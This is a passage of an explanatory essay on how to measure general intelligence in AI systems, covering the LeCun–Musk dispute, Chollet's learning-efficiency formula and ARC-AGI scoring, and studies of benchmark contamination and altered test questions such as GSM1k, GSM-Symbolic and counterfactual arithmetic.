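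Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, challenged him within hours. In the post, which NDTV (2026) quotes in full, LeCun writes that level-5 driving, which requires no human help in any conditions, still doesn't exist. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, he says, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He adds that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training.

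LeCun has used the example of learning to drive for years. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reports that, while still at Meta, he said a system smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day. He reasons that an ability general enough to produce a difficult mathematical proof should also help with much easier tasks. If it doesn't, the ability is probably specific to mathematics and similar fields.

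A user who replied to the post answered that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. LeCun's own figures support this. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”* (2026), an article from a Vietnamese news site, reports his estimate that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years and receives about two megabytes of visual information a second. That comes to roughly 100 terabytes, about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. At the same rate, a 17-year-old would have taken in more than 400 terabytes before the first driving lesson. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Still, the 20 hours of driving practice clearly build on years of earlier learning. LeCun uses the estimate to argue that text is the wrong material for learning about the physical world, not that machines need too much data.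 The user's answer doesn't explain why billions of hours of driving data have not been enough.

Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Operators limit where these cars go, so they fall short of level 5. But a teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in all conditions either, and LeCun is holding the machine to a higher standard than the teenager. A third user compared the post to how they had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Lists of things AI can't do go out of date quickly, and the jump in robot scores between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that the robot example could too.

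The comparison also involves different systems, which is a problem because Claude worked on the proof while other software drives the cars. The absence of level-5 driving shows that the industry has not solved the problem of driving. It would show that Claude's abilities are uneven only if someone had put Claude in charge of a car and it had failed. LeCun could reply that a real superintelligence could design the driving software itself. That is a reasonable reply to Musk but a weaker one to Chen and colleagues, who claim only that models match individual people. As Johnson explains, they also deny that general intelligence requires control of a body, and cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

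Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion from the proof. He says in the Hindustan Times article *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that models have needed specialised knowledge, context and know-how to succeed in other fields, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He infers that models will soon be able to automate AI research, because he considers proving the Riemann hypothesis harder. His point about know-how supports much of the sceptics' case. If people have to supply the know-how for each new field, success in one field is weak evidence of success in the next. It would be stronger evidence if the model could acquire the know-how itself.

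Wang's inference also assumes that whatever is harder for people is harder for machines. Moravec's paradox is the observation that this is often false. Computers play chess better than any person, but walking is difficult for them. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues explain that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

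Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are not generally intelligent either. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. If they are right, LeCun's argument against Musk needs some care, because human ability is uneven too, and so uneven ability can't by itself disqualify a machine from human-level intelligence. A machine's gaps count against a claim about it only if they fall in areas that matter to that claim.

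LeCun and his opponents all have money at stake. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build systems that learn from the physical world, on the premise that language models alone are the wrong route. Musk and Wang run AI efforts that benefit from the belief that superintelligence is near.

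### Objections to the idea of AGI

Marcus regards AGI as a meaningful goal that current systems have not reached, so better results on better tests could change his mind. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject the concept itself. They call AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the companies using it. Their clearest example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In their view, talk of AGI helps executives attract public and private money while avoiding accountability. They say it also encourages politicians to expect that a program good at predicting words will solve problems such as homelessness or climate change.

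On this view, a higher score on a harder benchmark would not be evidence of AGI, because AGI has no definite meaning. This is a good objection to claims that leave AGI undefined, but not to claims that define it, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The motives behind a claim also don't determine whether it is true. Hanna and Bender are right that chatbots work by predicting words, but that describes how a model produces its output, not how many different tasks it can do. People can test the range of tasks without using the term AGI.

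## The case for measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Much of the dispute between the first two views is about how much of a high score comes from practice on that kind of test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposes making a system's preparation part of the measurement. He argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task by writing their own knowledge of the task into the system, or by giving it so much practice that it has little left to work out. With enough of either, a system may play superb chess and still be unable to learn draughts.

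A strong human chess player must have learned the game fairly efficiently, because nobody is born knowing chess or has time to play a hundred million games. The same skill in a program could come from its programmers' knowledge of chess or from an enormous number of practice games. Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

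### New to the system, or new to its developers

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet distinguishes several levels of it. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions doesn't generalise at all, because the table already contains every position it could meet. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as labelling new photographs of cats and dogs or passing next year's pharmacy exam. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 Chollet credited only living things with this level.

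A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop at the top of the stairs in a house it has never been in before because its designers thought of stairs and fitted a sensor. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. He thinks a test of intelligence should look for developer-aware generalisation, where the situation is new to both the system and its developers, since otherwise the designers' foresight counts as the machine's intelligence.

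The distinction is harder to apply to language models, whose developers have not read most of the training text. A task could be new to every developer and still closely resemble thousands of practice problems their company had bought. To apply Chollet's idea, a tester has to treat everything in the training data as something the developers have already encountered.

### The formula

Chollet formalizes the definition using algorithmic complexity, which measures information by the length of programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input, so it is small if y already contains most of x.

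Take a task T and a level of skill θ that counts as success. Sol is the shortest program that reaches this level in the final evaluation. The curriculum C is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and Train is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the situations in C. With some of Chollet's indices left out, three quantities follow:

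GD = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dₜ)] / H(Sol)

GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the best training program does not supply. If a program that handles the training situations also handles the evaluation, GD is close to 0. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training, in its initial state S₀. E stands for experience, and each term in its sum is the useful information in the data at one step of training that the system didn't already have. Sₜ is the system at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives then. The information counts whether or not the system absorbs it, so a slow learner that has to see the same example again accumulates more experience.

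The intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

Avg_T is the average over the tasks. The weight ω_T is the value someone places on task T, and it also puts skills with different units on a common scale. Σ_C sums over the curricula that bring the system to the required skill θ_T, weighting each by its probability p(C). A system does well if it reaches high skill on tasks far beyond its training, after starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information. When GD is 0, the task contributes nothing, however high the system's score on it.

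In an invented example, two systems learn to draw up night rotas for a hospital, and both reach 90%. Each starts with half the information it needs, from general knowledge about hospitals and working hours, so P is 0.5. The training examples supply the other half, which makes GD 0.5 as well. The first system learns all it can from each example the first time, so its E is 0.5. The second has to receive the same information ten times, so its E is 5. With ω set to 1 and a single curriculum for each system, their values are

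0.9 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 5) ≈ 0.08.

The two systems would tie on a benchmark, but the formula gives the first a value five and a half times as high. If programmers had written the hospital's rules into the second system, it would have needed less practice, but P would have been higher. If the hospital changed its rules, the second system would probably need many more examples than the first to learn the new ones.

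### Grid puzzles

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids, each paired with an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns input into output, apply it to a new input, and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the input shows a diagonal line that stops short of a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues to the obstacle and bounces off in a new direction. Nobody tells the solver that the coloured cells form a line, or that lines can bounce. The next puzzle has a different rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern.

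The design follows the terms of the formula. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by remembering an earlier one. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, which keeps experience small. To control priors, Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of basic ideas that people seem to have from birth or very early childhood, such as the persistence of objects and some grasp of counting and basic geometry.

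Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes tests in which 407 people spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each grid they attempted. Neither version is trivial for a typical person. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that on version 1's evaluation set, people solved 47.8% of puzzles on average with one attempt and 64.2% with three, although 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The claim that the puzzles are easy for humans is therefore true of people as a group more than of any one participant.

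### How scores on the puzzles rose

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of the two earlier tests. In the first public contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program searched huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations for ones that fitted the examples. People had chosen those operations, so in Chollet's terms much of the program's skill came from priors. Programs of this type dominated for the next three years.

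The 2024 contest brought a different method, test-time training, in which a model adjusts its internal settings to a puzzle's few examples before it answers. The best score rose to 53.5% according to the foundation, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits a team called MindsAI with 55.5%. OpenAI scored 75.7% at the end of 2024, the result that changed Chollet's mind about what AI can do. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on version 2, after training a small model on artificial puzzles and then adjusting it to each new one. The contest scores understate what was possible at the time because entrants had a tight computing budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

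The foundation adds that language models without extended reasoning still did badly on version 1 in March 2026, even though more data and larger models had for years raised scores on most other benchmarks. This is good evidence that the puzzles measured something those benchmarks missed. It also counts against the idea that a single ability explains all the scores.

However, the foundation believes that models have since become skilled at the puzzles through practice too, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few possible rules are new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta in its reasoning on version 2. ARC uses the same colour code,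 but the testers' instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark, so the model had clearly encountered ARC data. That doesn't establish how much of its score came from practice, because a model could pick up the colour code from public discussion of the puzzles.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games, partly to make such preparation harder and partly to test abilities that a still picture can't. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore to discover the rules and the goal, and then plan. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Because the player sees the result of every action, it can discover during the game that a guess was wrong. Versions 1 and 2 gave little opportunity for this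 because they showed all the evidence at the start.

The score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level the foundation calculates

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. To find h, the foundation ranks those who finished the level by how few actions they used and takes a player around the middle. The min term limits the reward for beating people, so that one clever exploit can't dominate the result. (As printed, the formula allows up to 132% on a level, although the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%.) A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 receives (10/100)², or 1%.

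The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose the human baselines for five levels are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 actions. A model finishes the first four in 10, 30, 25 and 60 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0.64 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 ≈ 0.29.

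A further rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels the model finished, here 10/15, but this model is well below the cap. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from wasteful play more sharply. Without the squaring, the model would have scored about 43%, so a model can score low despite a good deal of success. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that an ordinary person would finish them all.

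*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But relative human action efficiency counts only moves inside the game, not the model's thinking or what it learned beforehand. If a company trained a model on a million home-made games, E in Chollet's formula would be very large, but the action count would not reflect any of that training. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private, making them unlike the public ones, and leaving specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But outsiders can't see what a developer trained on. A high score is evidence that a model plays unseen games efficiently, but showing that it learned efficiently in Chollet's sense would also require an account of its training. What the scores mean also depends on the software that testers put around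 a model.

Playing a game efficiently does not necessarily show that a player adapted during it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that action counts show differences that success rates miss, but should not define good reasoning. A player who uses five moves to check a guess scores lower than one who guesses correctly at once, even though the second player never had to change their mind. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to look at what the player did after evidence contradicted a guess.

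### Reporting transfer as a curve

The ARC tests give every system roughly the same help and compare the results. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes varying the help and reporting how performance changes. This makes explicit the adaptation budget, which is the examples, attempts, computing and human help that a system receives to adjust to a new task. The monograph counts both the examples from the new task and the human decisions, including how to word a prompt and how to set up further training.

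The table gives invented results for two systems that have learned to read one supplier's invoices and now have to read another's.

| Examples from the new supplier | Human decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 60% | 90% |
| 500 | 0 | 90% | 65% |

B's vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy after only 20 examples without mentioning the fifteen decisions an engineer made to reach that figure. Without the engineer, A does better. The monograph favors systems like A, which need more examples but no human decisions, because with B a person does much of the adapting. A company with only 20 old invoices and a good engineer could still reasonably choose B. The full curve gives a buyer grounds for either choice, which a single accuracy figure does not.

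The monograph also recommends plotting curves for tasks at several distances from the original. Invoices in a new layout would test near transfer, and employment contracts would test transfer to a less similar task. A system whose performance declines gradually with distance adapts differently from one that does well on similar tasks but drops sharply on more distant ones.

The monograph is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its proposal also needs a fair way to count human decisions, since choosing between two prompts is a much smaller decision than redesigning the software. Its budget doesn't include computing or attempts either, so a system that spent a week retraining for every new supplier would look more adaptable than it was. Even so, the curve is much easier to produce than a value for Chollet's formula.

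### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate that formula for a real system. Computer scientists have proved that no program can find H(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search all possible texts and print the first one that no program under a million characters can produce. This is a contradiction, because the short program is itself under a million characters.

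Approximations exist for some purposes, but here they would require estimating how much of a task's solution is already contained in the billions of numbers inside a trained model. Chollet accepts that measuring priors this way is impractical. He recommends that test designers state which priors a test assumes and restrict it to those, so the formula serves mainly as a guide to building tests. He also admitted that ARC does not measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles and that nobody had established ARC's validity, so an ARC score should not be read as a value of I.

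If testers can't measure priors, a fair comparison depends on finding ones that people and machines share. Chollet proposed core knowledge, but conceded that psychologists don't fully understand it and that his puzzles might not capture it well. Infants may learn that things bounce rather than expect it from birth, in which case the puzzle with the bouncing line partly tests experience with bouncing things. A language model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has read about geometry but has never watched a ball hit a wall, so it might fail the puzzle because it lacks a prior, not because it learns slowly.

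People also bring decades of experience to a new task, an objection LeCun met when he compared driverless cars with teenagers. ARC-AGI-3 avoids letters, numbers, familiar symbols and close resemblance to existing games. But the adults who set the human baseline had learned long ago to press a button, watch what changes, and try another. Chollet's formula would count this knowledge under P, and nobody knows how large P is for an adult. The ratio of human actions to a model's actions covers only the test itself and leaves out the very different experience that people and models bring to it. The ratio is more informative when the difference in experience is obvious. If people with no practice solve a puzzle that a model solves only after millions of similar ones, the model has clearly needed far more relevant experience, even though nobody can measure either amount exactly.

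*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, also questions whether efficiency is the right quantity to measure. It asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means, which matters because a system can learn from few examples but use a lot of computing. One speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skill efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is a manifestation of intelligence. It seems more defensible to treat efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence than as the whole of it. Suppose a model found a cure for a disease after reading every medical paper ever published. The reading would lower its score on Chollet's formula, but it would be strange to say that the discovery required no intelligence.

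A system can be useful without learning efficiently. Chollet himself holds that skill is the right measure when a system's only purpose is to handle a task exactly as specified. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans, and calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. A pharmacy whose software checks prescriptions accurately has no reason to care whether the software needed a hundred examples or a hundred million, because the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over every customer.

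Efficient learning matters to a pharmacy when its work changes. If a new class of drugs arrives, a model that can learn from the manufacturer's leaflet is useful the same day, while one that needs thousands of new examples isn't useful until its developer has collected them. The ARC Prize Foundation expects companies to first automate fields where they can gather the necessary data, check answers exactly and earn back the cost. Programming meets these conditions well, so a model that learns inefficiently may be very good at programming but poor at work that is rare, hard to check or changing faster than anyone can collect examples of it.

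## Do scores hold up on fresh and altered questions?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can change the questions and see whether the score changes. One way is to write new questions of the same kind. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse on these, while a model that has the skill being tested should do about as well as before.

Researchers can also alter existing questions. Some alterations should not change the answer, such as a new name for the person in a maths problem. Others should change it, so that a remembered answer is wrong. *ReverseMath* (2026) recommends pairs of problems that share a context but ask for different things. For example, one problem is to find the cost of six tickets from the price of one, and its partner is to find the price of one from the cost of six. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey,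 also describes small changes of wording that require different logic. All these tests give the model the whole question from the start, so they bear on across-task adaptivity but don't show how an agent copes when its surroundings change partway through a job.

### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test's questions and can work out 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72, or 72%. On a fresh test of equal difficulty it has nothing to remember, and it scores 60%. If m is the memorised share and s is the model's true skill, then

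old score = m + (1 − m)s

fresh score = s

drop = m(1 − s).

The size of the drop depends on the model's skill as well as how much of the test it memorised. A model that has memorised the same 30% but has a true skill of 95% scores 96.5% on the old test and 95% on the fresh one, because it could have answered nearly all the memorised questions anyway. So a small drop in a strong model's score is weak evidence that the developer kept the test out of the training data, but much better evidence that the old score was about right.

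A harder fresh test can produce the same drop without contamination. A model might score 72% on the old questions through skill alone, then 60% on new ones that are slightly harder. Researchers can't tell this case from the first one using the two scores alone, so they need separate evidence about difficulty, such as results from people who take both tests or from models trained before the original test existed.

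### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original ImageNet process as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. On the resulting 10,000 images, the models ranked in a similar order, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

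Researchers had been tuning their models on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, so the obvious suspect was overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to particular examples that it does worse on others. But overfitting should have hurt the later models most, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found that the models with the highest original accuracy lost slightly less. The relationship was close to a straight line,

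new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in per cent. A model at 60% would fall by 13.6 points and a model at 80% by 11.4.

They then tested whether the choice of photographs mattered. They knew what share of the workers had picked each photograph as showing the object, and they built three test sets from the same pool, removing wrongly labelled images by hand.

| Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
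|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of how researchers select photographs can thus move accuracy by 14 points, more than the whole drop they were trying to explain. But how often workers picked the photographs doesn't fully explain the drop. They picked the original ImageNet photographs 71% of the time, so by this measure the set at 73% should have been no harder than the original. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt a second, smaller benchmark, and its new images were harder for models, but people did about as well on them as on the old ones.

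### Fresh school mathematics

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care over difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark. Human writers, working without help from language models, each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

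Three checks suggest that GSM1k matched GSM8K well. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed each did about equally well on both sets.

Since a difference in difficulty has largely been ruled out, a drop is good evidence that a model's old score was inflated. The largest drops were about 8 points, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, as expected if they had partly memorised it. But even the inflated scores reflected some skill. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

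The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers either filtered the training data more carefully or produced models strong enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The arithmetic also supports this explanation, since a model with 95% skill would lose only 1.5 points if it had memorised 30% of GSM8K, and the margin of error on 1,205 questions is about 1.2 points. We therefore can't tell from GSM1k whether the leading models had seen GSM8K, only that they could do school mathematics.

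### New numbers and useless facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 different ways. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that understands a problem should solve nearly all of its versions. The adaptation gap is the success rate on original tasks minus the success rate on changed versions with the same goal. It was about 8 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model (87% against 79.1%), and practically zero for GPT-4o (95% against 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

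That conclusion has since lost much of its support. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The 50 versions of a question share a template, so if the template is hard, all 50 are hard, and they can't be counted as independent evidence. After allowing for this, the researchers found that only 8 of the 20 models changed by more than chance could easily explain. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder and accounted for half of the remaining cases. For 5 of the 8 models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt wordings. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under a rival set of statistical assumptions.

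*GSM-Symbolic* also includes a test that is harder to dismiss, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on questions in which only names and numbers had changed, but 63.1% on questions with an irrelevant clause. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Most models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem without the added clause.

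Długosz and colleagues did not retest these questions, and statistical uncertainty could hardly explain a drop of over 30 points. But the drop may be partly due to the questions themselves. School problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so a pupil might also suspect that the small kiwis shouldn't be counted. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from this suspicion.

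### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

When a rule changes, the model has to give a different answer from the one it has usually seen. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a basic assumption in each. For example, they asked models whether a chess opening was legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and had them write programs in a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero.

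The simplest task Wu and colleagues set was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the second column counts nines. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units, so the answer is 82. GPT-4 got 100% of the sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When told to reason step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

GPT-4 seems to have mostly understood what base 9 means. When Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Base 9 may also be harder, since they acknowledge that its sums have slightly more digits on average. But GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 without step-by-step reasoning, even though base 8 sums are longer still. Base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is not, so familiarity seems to explain more of the difference than difficulty does.

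Familiarity did not explain everything, since on most tasks the models did better than chance under the new rules, and models that were better under the usual rules tended to be better under the new ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. The results also depended heavily on the adaptation budget. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap from base 10 shrank from about 60 points to under 12. A claim in 2023 that GPT-4 couldn't add in base 9 was therefore roughly right if the model was given no examples, but wrong if it was given 16.

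Two small models trained by reinforcement learning had a similar weakness two years later, when *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested them on questions whose premises contradicted known facts. The score of the larger model, which has seven billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and its written reasoning sometimes relied on the real fact instead of the one in the question. The leading models are far larger, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

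### Puzzles that get longer

Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard versions on four puzzles, varying the number of disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. Standard models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

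*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a model that has to write out every move of a puzzle may reach its output limit before it finishes, even if it knows the method perfectly. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The comment adds that some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model scored zero on them whatever it wrote. One of its authors credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution.

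Occasional errors could also make accuracy collapse well before a model runs out of space to write its answer. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the solution, it would solve the puzzle about 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. This would look like a sudden loss of reasoning, even though the chance of an error on each move stayed the same. Such a model would still be useless for a job that takes thousands of steps without checks, so the result is important even if the explanation in the title is wrong.

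The comment recommends letting models give the solution in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. That would separate knowing the method from carrying it out, but it would bring back the problem of recall. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have seen the program many times. A new puzzle with equally long solutions would avoid both problems.

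### Correct answers from unintended rules

All these experiments count correct answers, but a correct answer can come from the wrong rule. A group led by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle uses one simple concept that people usually find easy. One reason for such a set, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), is that ARC itself may be too difficult to be informative.

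The group tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Besides the output grids, they collected the rules that models and people gave in words, and judged by hand whether each rule was correct and whether the puzzle's designer had intended it. Models reached some of their correct answers using unintended rules. As an invented example, suppose a puzzle requires the solver to keep the largest shape and delete the others, and that shape happens to be red in every grid. The rule "keep the red shape" would get a perfect score, but it would fail if someone recoloured the grids.

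The method can also show ability that the score misses, since a solver may describe the right rule and then get one cell wrong. Its main weakness is that a model may state one rule and use another to produce its grid. Altering the puzzle is a stronger check. If the model keeps the red shape after recolouring, it was using colour, whatever rule it stated.

### Tests with errors in them

In 2026 OpenAI audited two benchmarks of software repair, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the audits show that flawed tests can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. These benchmarks give a model a description of a fault in a real program, then run automatic tests on its repair. Suppose the description asks for a warning when a user enters an impossible date, but the test accepts only the original programmer's exact wording. A model that writes a good warning in different words would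 fail, while one that had memorised the original repair would pass.

The combination of flawed checks and memorised repairs can make a very high score suspicious. If 10% of the tasks have checks that nobody could satisfy from the description alone, a perfect and honest programmer would score about 90%. A model that scores 95% must have used information that the description left out. At lower scores, the same flaws make models look worse than they are, especially models with no memorised repairs.

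Errors also complicate comparisons over time. The second version of FrontierMath, for example, includes Epoch AI's corrections to the first. If a tenth of an answer key is wrong, correcting it raises a perfect solver's score from 90% to 100% although the solver hasn't changed. A fair comparison of an older and a newer model therefore requires running both on the corrected problems.

### How current models handle altered questions

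The strongest models of 2026 seem much harder to distract than GPT-4o was, at least in formal logic. *QMFOL* (2026) gave models 576 logic tasks, then added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each.

| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.78% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.09% | 96.35% | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94% | 76.56% | 9.38 |
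| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.06% | 54.69% | 13.37 |

Gemini's gap is five tasks out of 576. The two rows for GPT-5.4 are the most informative because they show the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Most of the gap disappears with reasoning, so a report that "GPT-5.4 is easily distracted" could be true or false depending on that setting. Some small models also cope well. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step deductions and found that most of its open-weight models remained stable when 32 were added. Several made no errors with 128, though one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

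An irrelevant rule in a logic problem may be easier to ignore than a remark about small kiwis, which concerns the things the model is counting. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports this, finding that reasoning models became less accurate as the irrelevant material grew more similar to the question. They also reasoned for longer, apparently because they treated the material as useful. So the logic results don't show that current models would ignore the remark about kiwis.

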